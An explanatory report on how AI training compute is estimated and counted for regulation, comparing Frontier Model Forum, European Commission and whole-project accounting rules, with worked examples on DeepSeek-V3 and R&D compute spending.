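# Reporting and auditing growth in AI training compute and capability against historical baselines

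## What training compute, capability scores and baselines are

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, the computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of these operations are multiplications and additions. A whole training run can total 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

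Some developers publish these totals, and researchers estimate many of the rest. The European Union's AI Act also ties legal duties to them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that regulators presume a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ operations.

### Why regulators and researchers count operations

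The main practical attraction of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, once the model's size and the amount of training text are settled, whereas the model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) base much of their case for using compute as a regulator's first filter on this point. They add that a third party such as a cloud provider could check the figure without seeing the model's design, and that compute tracks cost, so a rule based on it mostly affects companies with large budgets.

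Training compute is worth tracking because it is related to what models can do. The evidence for this goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew. Their fitted exponent of 0.050 means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, provided the model's size is well matched to the compute budget.

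Loss does not directly measure usefulness or danger, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that compute only weakly predicts average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but uses it because it is simple to estimate.

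### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip does it. Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds), it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

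The similar spellings of these units cause confusion. Many writers use "FLOPs" as a plural, as in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary of the European thresholds by the law firm WilmerHale, while many hardware specifications use "FLOPS" for operations per second. Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP" for the amount. Older papers often use the petaflop-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

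Compute estimates can also be off by a factor of two because of how an operation is defined. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, warns that some measuring software counts the pair as one FLOP. Chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two.

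### Estimating compute from the hardware

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, both of which Epoch AI took over from OpenAI's earlier analysis *AI and Compute*. One starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, or the share of that peak speed the run achieved.

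The annex to the European Commission's guidelines does this calculation for an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Chip-hours already combine N and L, so they only need to be converted to seconds, and multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent. Multiplying these three figures gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the annex prints 6.5 × 10²³).

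Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty in this calculation. The peak on a datasheet is theoretical, and chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical values for language models between 20 and 60 per cent. Epoch AI suggests 30 per cent where nothing better is known, though it also lists a Google model, LaMDA, that reached 56.5 per cent. In the Commission's example, the estimate would rise about threefold, from 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation to 7.9 × 10²³ at 60 per cent.

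The Commission allows developers a margin of 30 per cent either side of the estimate they report. In this example the margin covers a true utilisation from 35 to 65 per cent, which excludes Epoch AI's default of 30 per cent. Outsiders usually have to guess at utilisation, which developers can measure for themselves.

H also depends on the number format, because a chip runs faster when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Erben and colleagues report that an 8-bit format typically doubles the speed of a 16-bit one. An estimator who uses the peak speed for the wrong format will therefore be off by a factor of two, even before accounting for utilisation.

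### Estimating compute from the model

The other method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, from input to prediction, it multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, it does two calculations of that size, adding four operations. One gives the correction for the parameter itself, and the other gives the error signal that the preceding layer needs for its own corrections. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a tutorial from the makers of the numerical computing library JAX, derives the same split of two operations forward and four backward.

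In the European Commission's example, a language model has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is a little under 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as one indication that a model is general-purpose. D counts every token processed, including repeats. Another model in the annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission uses about 10 trillion for D.

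The formula is an approximation, and it can go wrong in a few known ways:

- *Sparse models.* Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. For a model with 400 billion parameters of which 40 billion are active, entering the full number would overstate the compute tenfold.
- *Long inputs.* Language models also compare tokens with one another, and this work grows with the length of the input, not with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because the width of their models (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) was far greater than one twelfth of the input length. At a width of 4,096 the extra work equals the parameter work once inputs reach about 49,000 tokens. A footnote in the Commission's annex gives this condition with the number of *parameters* in place of the width,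 which looks like a slip: any model with a billion parameters would pass that test at any input length now in use.
- *Vocabulary tables.* Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, while the Commission's P is the total. The difference is small for large models. In the small ones of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the input and output tables hold between 15 and 67 per cent of all parameters.

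The simple formula works well for large models. Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose design is public. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count that allowed for input length. They also cite earlier work in which the hardware and architecture estimates usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some inputs. Such estimates are accurate enough to place a model on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but not to determine whether a model near a legal threshold has crossed it.

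### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithms

Reports give growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g. A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Rise per year in log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 months | 1.4× | 0.30 |
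| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.7× | 0.48 |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 2.0× | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 2.2× | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 3.2× | 1.00 |

The row for fourfold growth shows the rate that Heim and Koessler use for training compute, and they express it both ways. The growth factor for part of a year is a root of the annual factor, so tenfold growth in a year means about 3.2-fold growth in six months, not fivefold.

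Analysts compare this kind of growth in logarithms because an ordinary chart makes steady growth look like a sudden take-off. If a quantity starts at 1 and quadruples every year, it grows to 4, 16 and 64. The yearly increases are 3, 12 and 48, so each one exceeds all the earlier ones combined, even though the growth rate has not changed. The base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.60 every year, which plots as a straight line, and any acceleration bends that line upward.

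The slope ratio, which is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one, also only makes sense with both rates in logarithmic form. If growth rises from fourfold to fivefold a year, the line on the logarithmic chart becomes 16 per cent steeper (0.70 against 0.60), and the doubling time falls from 6.0 months to 5.2. Dividing five by four would instead give an increase of 25 per cent. The line would be twice as steep only if growth reached sixteenfold a year.

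### Capability scores and baselines

A capability score measures how well a model performs. The simplest is the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. This percentage stops being informative as models approach 100. A capability index avoids this problem by combining a model's results on many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single estimated score. The main public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A time horizon can double, as compute can, but an index has no natural zero, so people report its growth in points per year, and it is meaningless to say that one model scores "twice as high" as another.

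A baseline is a past period, and its rate of growth, with which someone compares present growth. A claim that growth is "faster than before" has no definite meaning unless it names a baseline. Suppose a quantity doubled every year for three years, then quadrupled every year for three more, and is still quadrupling every year. Measured in doublings per year, its present growth is twice as fast as in the first three years, the same as in the last three, and a third faster than the average over all six.

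Measurement errors matter less over a long baseline. If a developer reports fourfold growth between two models a year apart, and each figure may be off by 30 per cent in either direction, the true growth could be anything from 2.2-fold to 7.4-fold. If the models are five years apart and reported growth averages fourfold a year, the same errors leave a range of 3.5-fold to 4.5-fold a year. But a long period is also more likely to include a real change in the growth rate, and the analyst then has to decide whether to split the trend line and at what date, called the breakpoint.

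### What people disagree about

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic above. The disputes are about what to feed into it, and they come down to four questions.

One question is which compute to count. A finished model may depend heavily on training data generated by other models and on experiments that its developer discarded, and a total that includes the compute for these can be much larger than one that covers only the final training run. Another question is whether compute is the right quantity to measure. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, and Hooker (2024) doubts that regulators can learn much about risk from compute. Heim and Koessler set out to answer Hooker's objections.

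People who agree on both points may still choose different past periods for comparison and so disagree about whether anything has sped up. The developer holds the chip logs and token counts, so everyone else has to rely on what it chooses to publish. Erben and colleagues split the checking into two jobs, confirming the figure a developer has declared for a training run and finding runs it has not declared. Neither of the two formulas helps with a run that nobody outside the company knows about.

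## The case for a simple count of the operations that made the model

The narrowest way to count compute is also the easiest. It adds up the operations that shaped the finished model and leaves out the rest of the project. Its supporters don't claim that the total measures danger. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the two are linked only by a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. But a skill can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm it does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

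### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautionary safeguards as soon as a model exceeds the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if testing shows they aren't needed.

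A crude measure can justify a light duty, such as sending a notification, but burdensome or final requirements need a measure that tracks risk more closely. Regulators in other fields already follow this principle. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

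A first filter must be hard to evade as well as available before training. A developer might lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less useful, but cutting compute makes the model worse if the training method stays the same. Better methods can achieve the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as the field's gradual progress, not as evasion.

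For a similar reason, they consider the exact details of the counting method "not critical". The compute of the largest runs is growing about fourfold a year, so an error of 30 per cent equals a little over two months of growth.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of general data. They would exclude post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. They argue that the scaling laws that justify using compute at all describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. Other companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so a rule that included this work would require remeasuring the model each time.

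The argument from size has weakened. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, report that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. They say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier, and their counting rules include post-training. The practical argument still holds for companies that adapt someone else's model, but it is much weaker for the original developer, which has records of its own post-training.

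### The Frontier Model Forum's principles

Heim and Koessler refer to *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) for the details of counting. This brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, sets out seven principles.

First, a simple count treats every numerical operation the same, whatever its precision. The Forum counts this way because capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree, noting that at an equal operation count, a model trained in a 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore roughly double its reported compute with the same chips and running time.

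The Forum lets developers choose between the two standard formulas. It considers the formula based on the model's design more precise, but accepts a rough estimate from chip-days as a first step. A developer whose rough estimate falls far below a threshold has little reason to refine it.

The third principle excludes recomputation. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. The Forum leaves out these repeated operations because they save memory without making the model more capable. Recalculating every activation amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter and token by a third, from six to eight.

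Discarded versions and branches don't count either, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues defend this exclusion by comparing such experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer but isn't counted in anyone's compute total.

The Forum then defines what counts as a single model. If a developer combines several separately trained models and trains the result further, the combined models are treated as one and all their compute counts. A chatbot and a safety filter that screens its answers remain two models, even if users only use them together.

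Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent. A developer can therefore ignore minor parts of the calculation, such as the normalisation steps between layers or the small networks that choose which part of a sparse model handles each token.

The last principle limits how often developers report. They often produce many post-trained variants of one pre-trained model, and assessing each would take a lot of work and add little information. The Forum therefore proposes that they report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months, chosen using benchmarks or the developer's overall judgement. Developers could still report other variants, such as a widely used one.

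The Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capability, and it presents compute thresholds as a temporary arrangement until capability thresholds are mature.

### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute in the annex to its guidelines. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model passes the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which under the AI Act's recitals includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because techniques change too fast. As a general rule, it says developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

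Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the public has no access to it, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the best 10. The developer must also count the compute behind any existing parameters that it merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

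The Commission then lists compute that developers may leave out:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.
- Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because they diagnose the model without improving it.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments, because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. This is also how they differ from discarded samples, which the developer needed in order to select the data the model learned from.
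- Training the parent model in distillation, a method in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, often called the teacher.
- Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.
- Recomputing activations to save memory.

The annex gives no reason for exempting parent and auxiliary models. Erben and colleagues suggest it is because nobody can reliably work out how much of a model's quality comes from the compute used to train these other models. The exemption covers only their training. If a teacher model generates private training data, the forward passes used to produce it still fall under the rule on synthetic data.

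### Where the two rulebooks differ

| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | All count equally | All count equally |
| Recomputed activations | Left out | Left out |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Left out | Left out if only people learned from them |
| Private synthetic data | No specific rule | Generation counts, including discarded samples |
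| Training of teacher and reward models | No specific rule | Left out |
| Separately trained models, later combined | Count together if the developer trains the result further | Count together even after simple averaging |
| Tolerance | Under 5% for approximations | 30% for the whole estimate |
| Later variants | Report the best one per period | Treat the developer's later work as part of the same model |

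The Forum's 5 per cent tolerance covers simplifications in the calculation, while the Commission's 30 per cent covers every source of error, including a wrong guess about utilisation.

Synthetic data can add a lot to the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Now suppose 0.5 trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data from another model of the same size. If the developer kept one in ten of the tokens it generated, it generated 5 trillion. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter for each token, so it took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's total is therefore 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

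Most of that increase comes from the discarded samples. If the developer had kept everything it generated, the total would have been 9.2 × 10²⁴. If the synthetic data had been public, the total would have stayed at 9 × 10²⁴, even though the model would have been the same. The exemption for public data was made for practical reasons, but it can invite gaming.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that other developers could train on the same data and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced it. They also want to treat companies that generate data in-house the same as those that buy it. They concede that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation. Their rule is easier to apply, but the Commission's follows the text of the law more closely.

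Their alternative counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They test this on AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, some 500 times less. The search counts because its results were tailored to the system's current state and would have been much less useful for training another system. Even a fairly narrow rule can therefore include far more computation than updating the final model's parameters.

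The two counts also differ widely for combined models. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer that builds one sparse model from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. They would normally count only the largest of the ten, because they argue that combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP before any further training. The Commission's rule gives 10²⁶ FLOP, because it includes the compute used to train all the reused parameters.

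### What a 30 per cent margin means

Developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, stays within the Commission's 30 per cent margin. They must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training has finished.

With a 30 per cent margin of error, a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP means the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The upper end is 17 per cent above the 10²⁵ threshold. A reported figure rules out a breach only if it is below about 7.7 × 10²⁴, since 1.3 times that is 10²⁵, and it guarantees a breach only if it is above about 1.43 × 10²⁵. Between those two figures, an estimate can meet the Commission's standard of accuracy and still wrongly place the model above or below the threshold.

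The Commission deals with part of this problem by requiring a developer whose estimate falls below 10²⁵ FLOP to monitor its compute during training and throughout the model's life, and to notify if the total reaches the threshold. Post-training could easily raise the total that far. If the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP covered only pre-training, and post-training made up 20 per cent of the total, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the final figure would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

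Thirty per cent is also a demanding standard for some developers. Erben and colleagues compared hardware and architecture estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the higher estimate is correct, a developer that reported the lower one is outside the margin. This error is tolerable in a first filter when models differ in compute by factors of ten or more. It is harder to defend for a model close to the threshold, where the developer's choice of assumptions can decide whether the extra duties apply.

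### When developers should notify

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues examined when a developer can be said to know this. When the developer is planning its data centres, three to twelve months before training, its estimate of the compute is still very uncertain. By the end of training the amount is certain, but the regulator can no longer act beforehand. They chose the point when the developer commits its resources to pre-training, because it has then fixed the design and reserved the chips but has not yet used most of the compute.

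The study is inconsistent about how early that is. Its timeline puts the commitment between a few days and two weeks before training, but in its summary developers finalise their allocation of compute three to four weeks before. Under the two-week deadline, a developer that knows four weeks ahead must notify before training begins, while one that knows only four days ahead could wait until ten days into the run.

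Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice in three stages, first once they have allocated the compute, then in more detail after training, and again when the model is final. The first notice would describe the chips, expected utilisation, planned duration and method of estimation. It could include little about risk, because the model would not exist yet. In its guidelines, the Commission likewise expects developers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts.

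This timetable assumes that training has a clear beginning. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification by a developer that updates a model continuously could depend on when it commits to a training programme that will cross the threshold within a set period.

### Updating the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Falling hardware costs also support raising it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $7 million, and they cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller companies over time.

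Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach a given capability with less compute each year. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, since a lower threshold would also catch many old models. The Commission can instead designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. But it must first notice the model, and the threshold was meant to help it do that.

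They considered tying the threshold automatically to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep pace with the frontier, but developers would find it harder to plan and could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. At fourfold annual growth, each review would have to allow for compute doubling before the next one. The proposed increase to 10²⁶ would offset only about 20 months of growth at that rate.

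The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and can revise its guidelines whenever it considers this necessary. The main changes to the AI Act in 2026 came through the Digital Omnibus, a law that mostly postpones and simplifies other duties. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 30 July summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the compute threshold among the Omnibus's effects.

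The same summary gives two dates for the guidelines, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The European Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025, so the July date in the summary appears to have the wrong year. The summary describes no revision to the counting rules and still gives 10²³ FLOP as the mark of a general-purpose model. Neither source establishes whether the Commission revised the guidelines on 28 April, or whether it has adopted a separate delegated act on the threshold.

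## The case for counting the whole project

The Forum's and the Commission's rules both leave out some work that the developer paid for and that improved the model. A company can exploit this by moving compute out of the final training run, for instance by putting much of it into a teacher model and then using little compute to distil the final model from that. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the "distillation loophole" and doubt that a standard which leaves it open can achieve much. They would count everything the developer put into the model, with two exemptions.

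### What the seven principles count

The basic principle is to count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends "upstream of the final AI system". An operation counts even if the finished model didn't strictly need it. Training often involves many multiplications by zero, for example because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. These count because the chips still perform them, and developers use such techniques because they often improve the model. Work also counts however far removed it is from the final training run, including preparing the data and training a teacher model. Casper and colleagues want a rule this broad because developers with a reason to report a low figure will look for activities that a narrower definition misses.

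The second principle exempts models and datasets that anyone can obtain for free. Records of their development are often unreliable, and they give every developer the same starting level of capability. Anything the developer buys still counts, including queries to another company's model and work it hands to partners. As a safeguard, Casper and colleagues add that regulators could still count resources the developer itself released shortly before the project began, say within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude its development from the count.

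The other exemption covers work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for national security risks. Counting this work would discourage developers from doing it. But developers can present capability work as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor can check.

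These exemptions can make the whole-project count smaller than the European one. Suppose a developer starts from another company's open model, which took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own. The European Commission includes the compute behind any parameters the developer starts from, so the Commission's cumulative count is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would count only 4 × 10²⁴. They suggest that regulators may want a separate rule, like the one in SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill, for developers who build on an open model that has already passed the threshold.

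### Itemised reports and separate thresholds

The remaining four principles deal with reporting and thresholds. Developers may use reasonable estimates where they can't get exact figures. For example, a company that queries a competitor's closed model doesn't know how many operations each answer took, but it can estimate the number from the price. Casper and colleagues compare this to the "fair value" estimates that accountants use for assets without a clear market price.

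Developers would also have to produce an itemised report. For each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, it would give:

- what the activity was and what it was for
- whether it relied on open resources, and how
- whether its only purpose was to reduce risk
- the reasons for any estimates
- the calculation
- the resulting cost and compute

This way, every exemption and estimate comes with a written reason that someone can challenge. Regulators would also learn how the industry's spending is changing.

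The sixth principle sets separate thresholds for cost and compute, and exceeding either would trigger the duties. With only one threshold, a developer could substitute money for compute or compute for money. For example, it could pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate the data with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot. Each measure also provides a check on the other. A developer may not know how much compute was used for the services it buys, but its invoices show what they cost.

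The cost measure is narrower than it sounds, because Casper and colleagues' definition of development excludes human labour, operations and hardware purchases. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) includes hardware, energy and research staff in its costs. Anyone writing a working standard would have to decide whether data written by a developer's own employees counts as a technical cost or as labour.

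Finally, regulators would update the thresholds and counting rules, perhaps every three or six months, because new methods change how much compute a project needs. Casper and colleagues don't recommend a particular threshold. That matters when comparing their rule with others, because a broad count with a high threshold could cover the same companies as a narrow count with a low one.

### Checking the DeepSeek-V3 example

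Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. They point out that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and that V3's widely quoted cost of about $6 million leaves out R1's training.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supports both points. It gives a total of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments.

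According to the report, an internal R1 model answered problems in mathematics, coding and logic. DeepSeek used these answers to help train expert models for each field, and those models then generated the examples that DeepSeek used to train V3. When DeepSeek tried this kind of data on an older model, that model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent. The cost table has no separate line for R1 or the expert models.

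DeepSeek published R1's cost only later, in the supplementary material to a revised version of its R1 paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the work took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000. Of those hours, 101,000 went to a preliminary version called R1-Zero, 5,000 to creating training data and 41,000 to R1 itself. Adding the $294,000 to V3's cost raises it by only 5 per cent, to $5.87 million.

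R1 was cheap because DeepSeek built it on V3's pre-trained parameters, and V3's total already includes the cost of training those. The V3 report doesn't establish that its internal R1 was the same model as the published one, and an earlier version built on different parameters could have cost more. Casper and colleagues are right that the accounting left out the teacher's training, but on the published figures the omission was small and doesn't show the "large hidden costs" they describe.

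Experiments were probably a larger omission. DeepSeek first tried R1's methods on a smaller model using A100 chips, but its cost table lists only H800 hours. For the V3 project as a whole, The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, a range too wide to be very informative.

The narrow figure is credible. Epoch AI used the model's design to estimate that V3's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This implies a plausible utilisation of 23 per cent, and Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported. Epoch AI guessed that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later published. R1's post-training accounted for about 5 per cent of the total published hours, well below the 20 per cent of compute that Erben and colleagues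 reported.

### One project under three rules

A hypothetical project shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model, uses it to generate private data, and trains a final model on that data and ordinary text. Its failed branches and experiments teach the staff useful lessons but contribute nothing directly to the final model. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

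| Activity | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Post-training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | no rule | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher model | 8 | no rule | – | 8 |
| Training reward models | 0.2 | no rule | – | 0.2 |
| Failed branches and experiments | 9 | – | – | 9 |
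| Recomputation | 1.5 | – | – | 1.5 |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **28.5** | **8** | **9.5** | **28.2** |

The Forum's total is 8 without the activities that its brief doesn't address. The Commission's total is 9.5, just under its threshold of 10. The whole-project total is almost three times that threshold.

The teacher model accounts for 8 of the 18.7 units between the Commission's total and the whole-project total. Casper and colleagues list the Commission among those who count teacher models, but they were writing about a draft of the European guidelines, and the final version exempts the teacher's training.

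Failed branches and experiments account for another 9, which brings the total to 28.2. Including them fits Casper and colleagues' argument better, because they criticise the Forum for leaving out discarded branches. A strict reading of "upstream of the final AI system" might exclude them, since nothing from an abandoned branch enters the model, and the total would then be 19.2.

The broad count is harder to manipulate. If the developer moves 3 units from pre-training to the teacher, the Commission's total falls from 9.5 to 6.5, while the whole-project total stays at 28.2. But a developer could lower the broad count by using someone else's teacher. With a free, open teacher, the 8 units drop out and the total is 20.2. A competitor's closed model would probably give much the same result, because Casper and colleagues count what the developer "directly incurs", which would include the price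 of the queries but not the competitor's training run.

Counting recomputation could also mean that two developers train identical models on identical data but fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one had chips with more memory. With an open teacher and the strict reading of "upstream", the total is 11.2 if recomputation is counted, which is above the threshold, and 9.7 if it isn't, which is below.

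Measuring growth requires using the same rule throughout. If a developer reported this project under the Commission's rule one year and an identical project under the whole-project rule the next, the developer's compute would appear to have tripled. Compute that grows fourfold a year takes about nine months to triple.

### How much compute goes into final runs

Real companies seem to spend an even larger share outside the final run than this invented one. Epoch AI used press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion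 and the total for research and development $5 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs of OpenAI's released models cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the released models together was about $500 million, or roughly 10 per cent of the $5 billion.

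The breakdown rests on an assumption about research compute and on leaked figures that included projections for the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would still be only about 7 per cent. Even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

Newer evidence comes from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research and development compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, allowing three months between spending and release.

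| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

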